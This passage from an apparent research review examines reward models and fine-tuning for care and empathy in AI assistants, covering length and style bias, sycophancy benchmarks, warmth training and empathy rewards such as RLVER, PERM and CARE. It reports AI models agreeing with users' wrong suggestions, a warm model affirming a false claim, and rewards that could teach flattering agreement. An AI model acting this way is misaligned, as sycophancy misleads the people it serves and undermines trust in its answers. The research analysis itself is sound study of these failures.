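| Qwen3, 8 billion | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites Skywork's higher scores on the hard chat pairs, 86.5% and 93.5%, for two Llama-based models with 8 billion parameters each. These are the developer's own measurements, but they show that a reward model can now do well when style and correctness conflict. Reaching these scores took 26 million preference pairs, which Skywork selected from a pool of 40 million. When Wang and colleagues trained a Gemma model on about 77,000 pairs from an older Skywork dataset, it ranked 90.5% of the easy chat pairs correctly but only 29.9% of the hard ones. A developer who uses ordinary public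 data can therefore still expect a reward model to do poorly on the hard pairs.

The hard score is informative only alongside the other two, because a model can also score high on it without rewarding correctness. SOLAR-10.7B had the best hard score among the twenty leading models of 2024, at 69.4%, but got only 57.5% of the easy pairs right. It seems to have favoured plain replies, which raises the score on hard pairs regardless of correctness, just as favouring elaborate replies does on easy pairs.

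Liu and colleagues also tested the HelpSteer2 team's idea that a separate verbosity score helps a reward model distinguish length from quality. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores clearly separated good from bad responses only on safety prompts, where one response refuses and the other complies. In mathematics and code, the scores of correct and incorrect responses overlapped heavily, so the separate correctness score did little to identify mistakes.

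A failure on a hard pair doesn't necessarily show a preference for style over substance. GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones. In the chat prompts, a concise correct response averages 40 tokens and a detailed incorrect one 406, so the longer response probably contains much more accurate information despite its error. If the error is minor, someone might reasonably find the longer response more useful. The normal pairs aren't perfectly matched either, since the incorrect responses among detailed, plain-text chat responses are about 16% longer on average.

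For care, the more serious limit is that the benchmark's styles differ in length and layout but were not deliberately varied in tact or warmth. Liu and colleagues also took their chat prompts from an existing collection and removed 286 that didn't concern factual knowledge, such as "How are you feeling today?" This was sensible for a test with right answers, but it removed many of the conversations in which manner matters most.

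### When the correction goes too far

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) designed a test that can detect whether a wrong answer scores well, or a right answer scores badly, because it is long. They had a Llama model attempt each of a set of school mathematics problems 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. They also had the model pad the correct solution without changing its answer, and the padded versions averaged 477 words.

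Fein and colleagues then counted how often a reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first using the concise version and then the padded one. The two rates should be equal, because padding shouldn't affect whether a right answer beats a wrong one. The reward model may still score the concise solution above the padded one, which a developer might well want.

All five of the tested reward models failed to some extent. The oldest, built on the small language model DeBERTa, could hardly distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of ordinary length, but it chose the correct solution at a high rate when that solution was padded. A developer who tested it only with padded correct answers would have thought it was good at mathematics.

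Several of the newer models had the opposite fault and chose the incorrect solution more often when the correct one was padded. The team attributes this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. Skywork's Llama-based model over-corrected in this way, yet its scores had a positive correlation of 0.27 with length across the varied responses in RewardBench 2. Longer responses may be better there, but the contrast is a reason not to describe a reward model as biased towards or against length based on one kind of material.

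Either fault could distort a reward for care. A reward model that has learned to penalise extra words might penalise those that respond to the woman's worry and draft the missing line, whereas one that favours length might give them no more credit than four sentences of stock sympathy. School mathematics suits this experiment because a solution can be lengthened without changing its answer. Padding is much harder to identify in a reply to a discouraged person, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off is harder to measure in open-ended writing.

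### Doubt and agreement

Fein and colleagues also tested expressions of doubt by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. They argued that scores should rank answers in this order, from best to worst: correct and direct, correct and hedged, wrong and hedged, wrong and direct. A hedge on a wrong answer is useful because it gives the user a reason to check. All five reward models instead scored the direct wrong answer above the hedged wrong one significantly more often than not. When the researchers hedged the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

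This fits the labels in HH-RLHF, where annotators penalised replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected. It matters for help because a reply's manner can be part of its substance. "You probably need to mention the certificate, but check the advertisement" gives the woman different information from an unqualified instruction, and is better advice if the advertisement is ambiguous.

The scores also depended on where an answer appeared in a list of options, with deviations of 2% to 28%. They also varied with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. To measure this, the team calculated how likely a given model was to write the response and compared that with the median for other models. The correlations with reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, though some were between 0.2 and 0.4. The responses in this part of the study came from ordinary data,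 not controlled pairs, so real differences in quality may explain part of the correlation.

Fein and colleagues tested sycophancy by changing the prompt instead of the reply. They took questions for which the reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. The table shows how often the reward model favoured a wrong answer when the user suggested it.

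| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Allen Institute for AI, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

When the user suggested a wrong answer, even the best model abandoned the answer it had ranked first on 23.7% of questions. The Allen Institute's model agreed with the user nearly always when the user was right and more than half the time when the user was wrong. If the woman wrote "I think the problem is my experience", a reward model like this might favour a reply that agreed with her over one that pointed to the certificate.

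The right-hand column is also odd, because a correct suggestion from the user shouldn't have lowered any model's score. Every model had ranked the right answer first before the suggestion, yet Skywork's Llama-based model fell from 100% to 89.3%, and DeBERTa fell to 60.2%. Some of what the test counts as agreement may therefore be instability, where any change to the user's message disturbs the ranking. For the stronger models, most of it is probably agreement, but a test that varies the prompt needs some way to separate the two.

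### Evidence that meaning counts

Reward models respond to more than surface features. The better ones correctly rank over 80% of RM-Bench's normal pairs, in which both responses have the same style. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides some further evidence from open-ended questions, which have no single right answer.

One study used 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society from a dataset that records what each user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply that addressed those needs and another that deliberately avoided them. Five people rated the replies from 1 to 5. On the user's personal criteria, the replies that addressed the needs averaged at least 4.84 in each subject area, and those that avoided them averaged at most 1.49.

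A language model wrote both replies on instruction, so a reward model might distinguish them by incidental differences in wording. To check, Ma and colleagues had another language model rewrite every reply with different vocabulary and sentence structure but the same meaning. The accuracy of six reward models changed by no more than 2.1 percentage points. Accuracy would probably have fallen if their scores had depended on particular wording.

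They also trained two simple classifiers to identify the chosen reply from style alone. One used the frequency of each of 150 function words, such as "the" and "but". The other used the number of tokens and sentences, average sentence length, variety of vocabulary and density of punctuation. Both were right about 61–65% of the time, depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues conclude that style isn't enough to tell the replies apart reliably.

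The six reward models did little better than the classifiers. They scored between 60% and 68% on the original replies in the paraphrase experiment, so style could account for much of their success. But the classifiers were trained on pairs from this benchmark and the reward models were not, so the reward models may not have relied on style in the same way. The paraphrase test is reasonable evidence that these models don't depend on exact wording, but weaker evidence that they respond to what the user needed, because a paraphrase can preserve length, structure and tone. Average accuracy can also stay the same while many individual verdicts change. The reported figures are inconsistent too. Skywork's Llama-based 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.0% on the original replies in the paraphrase experiment but averaged about 68.5% in the main results.

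The benchmark's main results can't show whether a reward model adapts to a person, despite its name, because the researchers withheld the user's profile. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.9% in its best subject area knowing nothing about the user beyond the question. Ma and colleagues explain that personal needs overlap with what most people want. One user with a problem at work, for example, wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor. The chosen reply encouraged a conversation with them, while the rejected one focused on technical matters, and many people would have made the same choice. The chosen replies were also somewhat better in general. On questions about society, people rated their helpfulness at 4.97 on average, compared with 4.30 for the rejected ones.

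The team did try adding the profile, up to ten of the user's earlier questions with the accounts that went with them. Accuracy fell, but it recovered, and often exceeded the original figure, when a separate model first turned the history into a list of what the user probably wanted. Given the true list, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 98–99% of the time. These results suggest that reward models can use a stated need far better than they can infer one. People often ask for help without stating the need, as the woman with the cover letter does.

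### When the user states both values and style

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied the person more systematically. Its 288 imaginary users combine 18 sets of values from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, with 16 sets of style preferences covering length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. For each of 24 conversations, GPT-4o wrote two replies that leaned towards opposite values, then rewrote each in all 16 styles. In one conversation, a user asks whether the assistant considers family important.

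The reward model receives a user's profile, a prompt and two replies, and should choose the reply that suits that user. The researchers tested two trained reward models from Skywork and four general language models that they asked to judge. With the full profile, the best of the six chose correctly about 75% of the time. When the profile contained only the relevant preferences, accuracy exceeded 99%. That figure is so high partly because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes under the same conditions. Still, the gap indicates that the models had trouble finding the relevant preferences among about 200 statements about a person.

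Reasoning helped in some cases. According to his profile, one user did not consider God important in his life but held fairly traditional views about children. GPT-4.1 Mini first chose a reply that affirmed religious faith. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before answering, it picked out the profile's statement about God and chose a reply that acknowledged secular alternatives.

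The researchers tested what happened when style and values conflicted. One reply expressed the user's values in a style they disliked, and the other used a style they liked but fitted their values less well. The researchers didn't specify which should take priority. All six models favoured style, by about 33 percentage points on average and by 46.6 for Skywork's Qwen-based model. The profiles contained far more statements about values than about style, so the researchers repeated the test with four of each, and the results still favoured style.

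Part of the explanation may be that the replies differed more sharply in style than in values. Ghate and colleagues note that the reply that fitted the user's values less well was sometimes only neutral, as in conversations about abortion. A cold reply and a warm one may differ much more obviously than a neutral opinion and a favourable one. It is also not clear that values should matter more than style. Someone who asks an assistant about family may care more about whether the answer is understandable than about whether it fits their outlook.

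The benchmark's definition of a correct choice is also questionable as a measure of help. When the choice depends on values, the benchmark counts the reply whose stance matches the user's as correct. A reward model with a perfect score would therefore favour replies that agreed with people's existing views, which comes close to the sycophancy that Fein and colleagues count as a failure. The cases differ because a mathematical answer can be wrong whatever the user thinks, while people can reasonably hold different views on religion or family. But a reply can respect someone's values without repeating them back. A caring reply to a religious person in trouble might take her faith seriously and still disagree with her.

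Without any profile, the models mostly favoured replies that were long, hard to read and cold or formal. The preference for coldness fits the labels in PRISM, the source of these prompts, where annotators preferred a neutral and formal tone. A real reward model might therefore consistently prefer formality, rather than giving a bonus for an attentive manner as in the cover-letter example.

### Changing the situation

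A fixed preference of either kind is a problem because the right manner depends on the person. Suppose the woman sends the same letter but adds, "Be blunt, the deadline is in ten minutes." The four replies stay the same. The table, again with invented scores, shows how two reward models rate them after this change. Both models gave the replies the original scores when the message was the original one.

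| Reply | Original message, both models | New message, fixed bonus for warmth | New message, tracks the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, names the certificate | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Attentive, misses it | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Curt, names the certificate | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Curt, misses it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Average value of an attentive manner** | **1.3** | **1.3** | **−0.3** |
| **Average value of naming the certificate** | **0.6** | **0.6** | **1.6** |

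No test with the original message could have distinguished these models. With the new message, the model with the fixed bonus still gives the kind but useless reply a 0.67 probability of beating the curt but useful one, while the other model gives it 0.13. A developer who runs such a test should compare the differences between scores, since the formula uses only those differences.

The exact numbers aren't important, and people may disagree about whether attentiveness should count against a response or merely count for less, since she asked for bluntness but a kind phrase would take her only a second or two to read. It would be hard to defend a reward that values the two manners the same way after her request as before it.

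A real test would need several versions of her message. In one, she might mention the deadline without asking for bluntness, so that a reward model must infer that time is short rather than match the word "blunt" to a curt reply. In another, she might write that she is close to giving up, which should make an attentive manner more valuable. A third could change something irrelevant, such as the employer's name, and the value of manner should stay the same. Without this third version, a reward model that became erratic whenever the prompt changed could pass by accident. The effect of correct suggestions in Fein and colleagues' sycophancy test suggests that such instability is common.

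EVALUESTEER is the closest of the four published tests to this design. It changes the stated user while controlling the replies, and warmth is one of the styles it varies. However, its profiles state which style a user prefers, so a reward model doesn't have to infer from a deadline or a third rejection what manner would help. These preferences belong to the user's general profile, so they don't change when the same person is in a hurry. Fein and colleagues' sycophancy test also changes the user's message, but the best reply should stay the same. Ma and colleagues vary how much information the reward model gets about a user, while RM-Bench varies only the responses.

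In each of the four, the correct choice comes from an answer key, a person's or program's check, a list of what the user wanted or an invented profile, so none of them measures an outcome. To find out whether the blunt reply was better for the woman, researchers would have to learn whether she corrected the letter and sent it within the ten minutes.

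## Judging and training care in emotional support

In most requests to a chat assistant, a caring manner accompanies some other help, such as correcting a letter. People who write because they are upset may want little more than someone to listen, help them calm down or tell them that they aren't being unreasonable. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan et al., 2026) cites surveys in which more than one in eight American adolescents and young adults, and nearly a quarter of American adults, used language models for mental health support. Developers who want to train an assistant for these conversations need a score for care, so they have to decide what counts as caring for someone.

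### What care is for

The ethics of care is a branch of moral philosophy that grew out of work by Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings in the 1980s. It starts from the fact that everyone sometimes depends on other people, and is concerned with what meeting another person's needs involves. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), the political theorist Joan Tronto treats care as a practice and not only a feeling. She divides it into four phases and pairs each with a moral quality. The last column of the table applies her scheme to grading an assistant.

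| Quality | What it asks of the carer | What a grader can see in one reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | To notice that someone has a need | Whether the reply picks up what the person wrote or implied |
| Responsibility | To take on the task of meeting the need | At most an offer of help |
| Competence | To meet the need well | Whether the advice is sound, if the grader can check it |
| Responsiveness | To attend to how the person receives the care | Almost nothing, because the person hasn't answered yet |

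Tronto includes competence because someone who means well and accepts the task but does it badly leaves the need unmet. By this standard, the attentive reply that misses the bookkeeping certificate is incomplete care.

Responsiveness is the hardest of the four to grade. For Tronto, it means relying on what the person says about her own position rather than imagining oneself in her place, and staying alert to how dependence can lead to abuse. A grader who sees only one reply can't know whether it comforted her, whether the assistant would have noticed if it hadn't, or whether she will now consult the assistant before every application. A score for one reply therefore mostly measures attentiveness and, where the grader knows the subject, competence.

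### Grading what a supportive reply does

Chi and colleagues worked with a clinical psychologist to define nine things that a supportive reply can do. They then sorted the nine into three groups using factor analysis, which finds ratings that tend to rise and fall together. Soothe covers validating feelings, calming the person and affirming their worth. Reframe covers offering another interpretation of events, explaining a psychological pattern and contradicting a judgement of blame. Endorse covers agreeing with the person about who is at fault, treating their guesses as facts and intensifying their emotions.

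For each of the nine, a rater first decides whether the reply does it at all and, if so, rates how strongly from 1 to 4. One of the Endorse scales, appraisal endorsement, covers claims about other people's motives or how things will turn out. Suppose the woman with the cover letter had written that the three employers never read her application. These made-up replies follow the scale.

| Level | Reply |
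|---|---|
| 1 | "From where you're standing, it feels as if they didn't read it." |
| 2 | "It does look as if they barely read it." |
| 3 | "They clearly didn't read it." |
| 4 | "They never read it, and the next employer won't either." |

The replies at levels 2 and 3 are not unkind, and a tired reader might find either one comforting. But the assistant doesn't know what the employers read, and a woman who believes the level 3 reply has less reason to look for a fault in the letter. Level 1 of the scale means no endorsement, yet a rater is supposed to reach it only after deciding that the reply does endorse.

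The scale for validating feelings comes closer to measuring attentiveness. A reply gets a 3 if it validates emotions that the person has named or that are obvious. To get a 4, it must identify a fear or vulnerability that the person hasn't named. The best cover-letter reply does this when it says that the woman has begun to blame herself. A rater can judge whether such a guess is plausible, but only the woman could confirm it.

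The team had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answer 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model answered each post three times: without special instructions, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Two language models from other developers graded the replies. Both personas soothed more than the default, the friend by 0.35 standard deviations and the therapist by 0.48. The friend also endorsed more (+0.21) and reframed slightly less (−0.08), while the therapist endorsed less (−0.10) and reframed more (+0.22). The friend's extra endorsement was mostly calm agreement about motives and blame, with no reliable increase in emotional intensity.

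Two raters from a university counselling programme checked 60 of the replies without knowing which persona had produced them. Agreement between the raters (weighted kappa) was 0.80 for Soothe and 0.69 for Reframe but only 0.40 for Endorse. Both AI judges agreed fairly well with the raters' average, at 0.63 to 0.72 across the three groups.

Chi and colleagues then showed the replies to 94 American adults with no such training. Each person compared the three replies to one post and rated their helpfulness from 0 to 4. The ratings were nearly the same, at 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. The participants also filled in a simplified version of the rubric. By majority vote, they identified 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked (60%), compared with 86% for Soothe.

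The researchers had asked these people to look for endorsement. Annotators who are only asked to pick the better reply would probably penalise it even less consistently. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to value soothing without learning anything about the endorsement that sometimes comes with it.

The 60% figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 75%, and even the trained raters often disagreed about endorsement. The study's title also overstates what its design can show, because its lay raters were judging replies to strangers. Someone quarrelling with her sister might be better than those raters at noticing that an assistant had taken her side, or she might notice it and be pleased.

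Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports on a study in *Science* in which people who received advice from chatbots preferred sycophantic ones to franker ones, even when the sycophantic advice was bad. Sycophantic advice about a personal conflict could also leave people less willing to apologise and more convinced that they were right.

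However, a worker whose employer has cheated her may need to hear that it was wrong, and Chi and colleagues accept that endorsing a moral judgment can be appropriate. They instruct their AI judges to describe what a reply does without deciding whether it suited the situation. The rubric is therefore useful for finding replies that someone should examine, but subtracting Endorse from the reward would train an assistant never to take anyone's side.

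### A template that people like

People tend to rate supportive replies from language models as more empathic than replies from other people. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, suggest that the models have learned a formula for empathy that people like. To test this, they broke replies down into ten tactics:

- expressing one's own emotion, as in "I'm so sorry to hear that"
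- empowerment, or praising the person's character and abilities
- validating feelings
- giving information
- paraphrasing what the person said
- reappraisal, or helping her think about the situation differently
- self-disclosure, or sharing a similar experience
- giving advice
- offering assistance
- asking questions

In the first study, three language models and hired writers with a background in psychology replied to 101 Reddit posts. Annotators marked the tactics by hand in 303 model replies and 290 human ones. A separate group rated the replies for empathy, and the models' average scores ranged from 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for the human writers. In the second study, a language model marked the tactics in 2,962 replies from newer models to 1,000 posts, and in the top-rated Reddit comment of at least 100 words on each post.

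The template the researchers found can open with an expression of emotion. Paraphrase and validation follow, in any order and as often as the writer likes, and then advice, information and more paraphrase. The reply can then alternate between comfort and advice.

| | Model replies that fit | Human replies that fit |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 83–90% | 40% |
| Second study | 60–83% | 6% |

In the model replies that fit the template, it accounted for 81–92% of the reply. But the template is loose enough that a thoughtful friend could easily follow it. The researchers also fitted it to the first study's replies, so the second study's figures are the fairer test. Part of the gap in the second study arises because the template has no place for self-disclosure, which 68% of the Reddit comments contained.

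Finding a template of tactics also reveals little about whether the words fit the person. A paraphrase, for example, has to use something the person wrote. "You left school at sixteen to look after your brother, and now he won't return your calls" and "it sounds like things are hard at home" both count as paraphrase, but only the first shows much attention. The study therefore shows that the models arrange their empathy in much the same way each time, but not that the empathy is superficial.

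The models also rarely ask questions, which is more troubling. In the first study, between 1% and 11% of their replies included one. An assistant that doesn't ask has to guess what the person needs, and it has no particular reason to expect a correction if it guesses wrong. Responsiveness in Tronto's sense can hardly begin until the person has had a chance to answer.

Training on ordinary scores won't discourage the template, because a reward model scores one reply at a time and the thousandth reply with the same structure can score as well as the first. The raters in these studies also had no reason to object to the repetition, but someone who wrote to the same assistant every night for a month might object to it.

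### Training a model to sound warm

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether a warmer manner makes a model's answers less accurate. The researchers fine-tuned five models (two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, a Qwen model and GPT-4o) to imitate examples, without using a reward model.

An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), describes the examples in detail. The team took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's 3,667 replies as if they came from the user's closest and most supportive friend. GPT-4o had to keep the facts and add little length. The conversations were spread evenly over six categories, including factual questions, creative writing and programming, so many of the users had probably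 shown no need for comfort.

In one example, a user asked the warm Mistral model who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. The model apologised for an earlier mix-up, told the user "You're absolutely right" and named John Swinney. The correct answer is Alex Salmond. The reply was warm but not attentive, since it apologised for a mix-up that hadn't happened and agreed with a claim the user hadn't made.

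The researchers compared each warm model with its original on four sets of questions. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, below the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. The gap between the warm models and the originals widened to 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. It shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

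Ibrahim and colleagues considered several other explanations. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest Llama model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only to 6.99 points. Finally, the team trained three of the models on the replies rewritten in a cold style, direct and without emotion. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above, and were consistently lower than the warm models'.

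### Whether warmth or the data did the damage

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) object that the experiment lacks a neutral comparison. Fine-tuning on almost any new material can make a model worse at tasks unlike that material, which researchers call distribution shift. Measuring the effect of warmth alone requires training another copy of the model on the same conversations with their original replies.

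They did this with 15,870 conversations from the same source and three models with about 8 billion parameters each. The table covers the four kinds of test that both teams used. "Data" is the change in score, in percentage points, after training on the unaltered replies. "Warmth" is the score of the model trained on warm rewrites minus the score of the model trained on unaltered replies.

| Test | Llama, data | Llama, warmth | Qwen3, data | Qwen3, warmth | DeepSeek, data | DeepSeek, warmth |
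|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | −2 | −4 | −5 | −4 | −14 | +9 |
| Common misconceptions | −9 | 0 | −9 | +3 | −3 | +1 |
| Honesty under pressure | −16 | +8 | +32 | +2 | −26 | +15 |
| Medical questions | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −10 | +1 |

Training on the unaltered replies lowered the score in 11 of the 12 cases. Training on warm rewrites lowered it further in only four, and never by more than 4 points. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on these conversations can lower the score without any added warmth, and that researchers who compare a warm model only with its original will sometimes blame warmth for the drop.

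It doesn't refute the earlier result. The cold models learned from the same conversations and largely didn't deteriorate, which suggests that the conversations alone were not to blame. But the data may have done less harm in that experiment, which used about a tenth as many conversations and a lower learning rate, or a terse style may improve factual answers enough to hide the harm. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

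The neutral comparison has a similar weakness. It compares unaltered replies with warm ones that a language model rewrote, and the model may have tidied up the warm replies in other ways too. A plain paraphrase of each reply would have been a better comparison.

The two teams also asked their questions differently. Ibrahim and colleagues had the models answer in their own words, while Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for the medical questions and the misconceptions. Since the warm models in the first study did well on standard tests but poorly in conversation, multiple choice may miss the problem. Shi and colleagues did measure sycophancy, but the untrained models gave the non-sycophantic answer only 4–6% of the time, so training had little room to lower that rate. Shi and colleagues also didn't test the models in the table on questions from sad or angry users, where the first study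 found some of its largest effects.

The paper's second experiment used 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, including some from the same benchmarks' training sets. In one version every reply was warm, and in the other the tone depended on the type of request, such as direct for mathematics and warm for mental health. With this data, most scores changed little. But uniform warmth lowered honesty under pressure in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points, and left each of them less honest than the version with varied tone. The experiment had no neutral version, so it can't establish with certainty that warmth caused the drop. The result is still hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that warmth is not the root cause.

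The experiments suggest that warmth added to every reply can reduce honesty or accuracy in some models, but that Ibrahim and colleagues probably overestimated how much of the decline it caused. Settling the question would require training models on neutral, warm and cold paraphrases of the same replies, then testing them in open conversation with distressed users who hold mistaken beliefs.

### Rewards built for empathy

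Neither set of fine-tuned models was trained to raise a score. Other researchers have built rewards specifically for empathetic conversation, and they define success in different ways.

In RLVER (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards), a language model plays a person seeking support and scores how that person feels as the conversation goes on. The assistant's reward comes from this score. The method at least tries to represent how the person receiving support feels, which a grade for the reply alone leaves out. But the feelings are simulated, and if the simulated person cheers up whenever she hears that she is right, the assistant will learn to say so. Even an accurate score would cover only how she feels during the conversation, so it could still reward sycophantic advice like that in the *Science* study, which presumably felt good at the time.

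PERM, another training method, described by Shi and colleagues, has the assistant write a short analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. A language model rates whether the analysis captures the user's point of view, how warmly and skilfully the reply is worded, and whether it meets a need that the user left unspoken. The reward is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating lowers it sharply, as when a warm reply addresses the wrong need. With ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.25, while the ordinary average would be 0.63.

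PERM also penalises very long output and adds a smaller score for qualities such as clarity, objectivity and accuracy, rated from a bystander's point of view. The judge has no reference answer for accuracy, so it rewards replies that seem accurate. PERM mostly rewards replies whose manner is caring and, as judged by a language model, suits the person.

Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* that what a person needs changes during a conversation, so the reward should change too. Their method, CARE (Context-Adaptive Rubric Evolution), distinguishes three kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy means understanding how the user thinks about the situation and helping to clarify it. Affective empathy means recognising and accepting what the user feels, without exaggerated or formulaic displays. Proactive empathy means strengthening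 the user's ability to move forward, which takes more than advice or general encouragement.

Before each of the assistant's turns, a rubric generator reads the conversation so far, gives each kind of empathy a weight and writes specific criteria for it. A judge then scores the reply on every criterion. If w is the weight of one kind of empathy and s̄ is the reply's average score on its criteria, then:

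reward = Σ(w × s̄), where the weights add up to 1

A man asks whether he could have prevented his wife's death. One reply focuses on his feelings of guilt and offers no advice. The other suggests that he take his questions to the doctor who treated her. The scores and weights in this example are invented.

| | Cognitive | Affective | Proactive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scores:* stays with his guilt | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | |
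| *Scores:* suggests the doctor | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | |
| *Weights:* his first message | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.71 and 0.42 |
| *Weights:* he asks what to do now | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 and 0.70 |

With equal weights throughout, the two replies would score 0.53 and 0.57, and the assistant would learn almost nothing from the difference. Weights that change during the conversation let the reward favour comfort when he first writes and practical help when he asks for it. This partly captures responsiveness, since the reward for each reply depends on what he said after the previous one.

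Huang and colleagues trained the rubric generator in two stages. They first trained it to imitate about 1,500 rubrics that a language model had written for existing support conversations. They then rewarded it for writing rubrics that scored the preferred reply higher in 2,800 pairs, with each preference decided by a majority vote of three people. They also rewarded it for giving the most weight to whichever kind of empathy the preferred reply showed most. The rubrics' priorities therefore still come from people's preferences between replies. If those annotators overlook endorsement as often as the lay raters did in Chi and colleagues' study, the training will do little to reward criteria that penalize it.

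Huang and colleagues trained the same small Qwen model with each method and tested it on three empathy benchmarks. SentientBench uses the kind of simulated user that RLVER trains with, EQBench3 uses role play and analysis of conversations, and EMPA tests whether empathy suits a particular persona. Each cell lists the scores from the judges DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.5, in that order.

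| Training | SentientBench | EQBench3 | EMPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9, 8, 32 | 43, 43, 32 | 15, 16, 23 |
| PERM | 10, 9, 27 | 49, 47, 35 | 17, 15, 17 |
| RLVER | 47, 53, 65 | 44, 44, 32 | 26, 15, 19 |
| RLVER with CARE's reward | 91, 99, 97 | 56, 60, 38 | 96, 84, 38 |

RLVER greatly improved the simulated user's reported feelings but hardly changed the EQBench3 scores. PERM raised the EQBench3 scores by a few points but had almost no effect on the simulated user's reported feelings. How the user reports feeling and how the model's manner is graded are evidently different targets, at least for a model of this size, and progress on one may not carry over to the other.

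CARE improved on both under all three judges. It also did better than RLVER on SentientBench, although CARE's reward uses the rubric instead of the simulated user's feelings. A model may learn more from detailed criteria at every turn than from a single number for mood. But the size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge. On EMPA, the DeepSeek judge gave the CARE-trained model 96 and GPT-5.5 gave it 38. The grader during training was also a DeepSeek model, which may have raised the DeepSeek judge's score on EMPA, although that judge was the strictest of the three on SentientBench.

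None of these benchmarks tests whether the model tells the person anything false, and this kind of training may make that more likely. When Shi and colleagues trained a Qwen model with PERM, its score on a set of counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, but its accuracy on trivia fell from 35% to 29% and its honesty under pressure fell from 26% to 20%. This was a single run on one model. Shi and colleagues also did not train a second model on the same conversations with a different reward, a control they had faulted others for omitting. The declines could therefore come from the empathy reward or from 500 steps of training on emotional small talk.

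In that run, mathematics scores stayed the same and coding scores rose slightly. Huang and colleagues report no systematic decline in mathematics, coding or instruction following after training with CARE. This is somewhat reassuring, but the same checks would have revealed little wrong with the model that had become less honest and worse at recalling facts.

CARE's definition of proactive empathy comes closest to naming a benefit, since it mentions a person's ability to move forward. But the judge still scores whether a reply looks likely to have that effect. None of the three methods uses reports from real people about what happened afterward, such as whether they slept better, called a brother or went back to work.

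### When manner is part of the help

In emotional support, a reward for care that ignored manner and scored only facts and advice would leave out much of what people come for. The grieving man knows that no reply will change what happened. If he feels that someone has understood why he keeps going over that week, he values that understanding in itself. It is a large part of the help, and he may want nothing further.

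Telling a model to limit its warmth can also make it less warm when warmth is appropriate. Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about personal struggles and grief, but to be direct about facts and not add unnecessary warmth. Its score on the counselling questions fell to 3.35, below the 3.67 it got when they told it to avoid emotional language altogether. They think the model took the instruction about unnecessary warmth too far.

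A model can comfort people without agreeing with them. In Chi and colleagues' data, Soothe and Endorse were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04, and the therapist persona soothed more than the default while endorsing less. A developer who scores the two separately can therefore reward a comforting manner without also rewarding agreement.

The value of a comforting manner may also depend on who offers it. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that people find the same reply less empathic when they believe an AI wrote it. We probably value another person's sympathy partly because she stopped what she was doing to give us her attention. A reward model scores only the words, so it may overrate how much they will mean to someone who knows an AI wrote them.

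The wording of a comforting reply can also determine whether it deserves credit. "Nothing you did could have changed this" would soothe the grieving man, but it may be false. "Of course you keep asking, you were the one looking after her" could soothe him just as well without making any claim about his wife's illness. A score based only on manner could rate the two replies equally, and he might prefer the first until he learned from her doctor that it was false.

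## What happens when a model is trained against the reward

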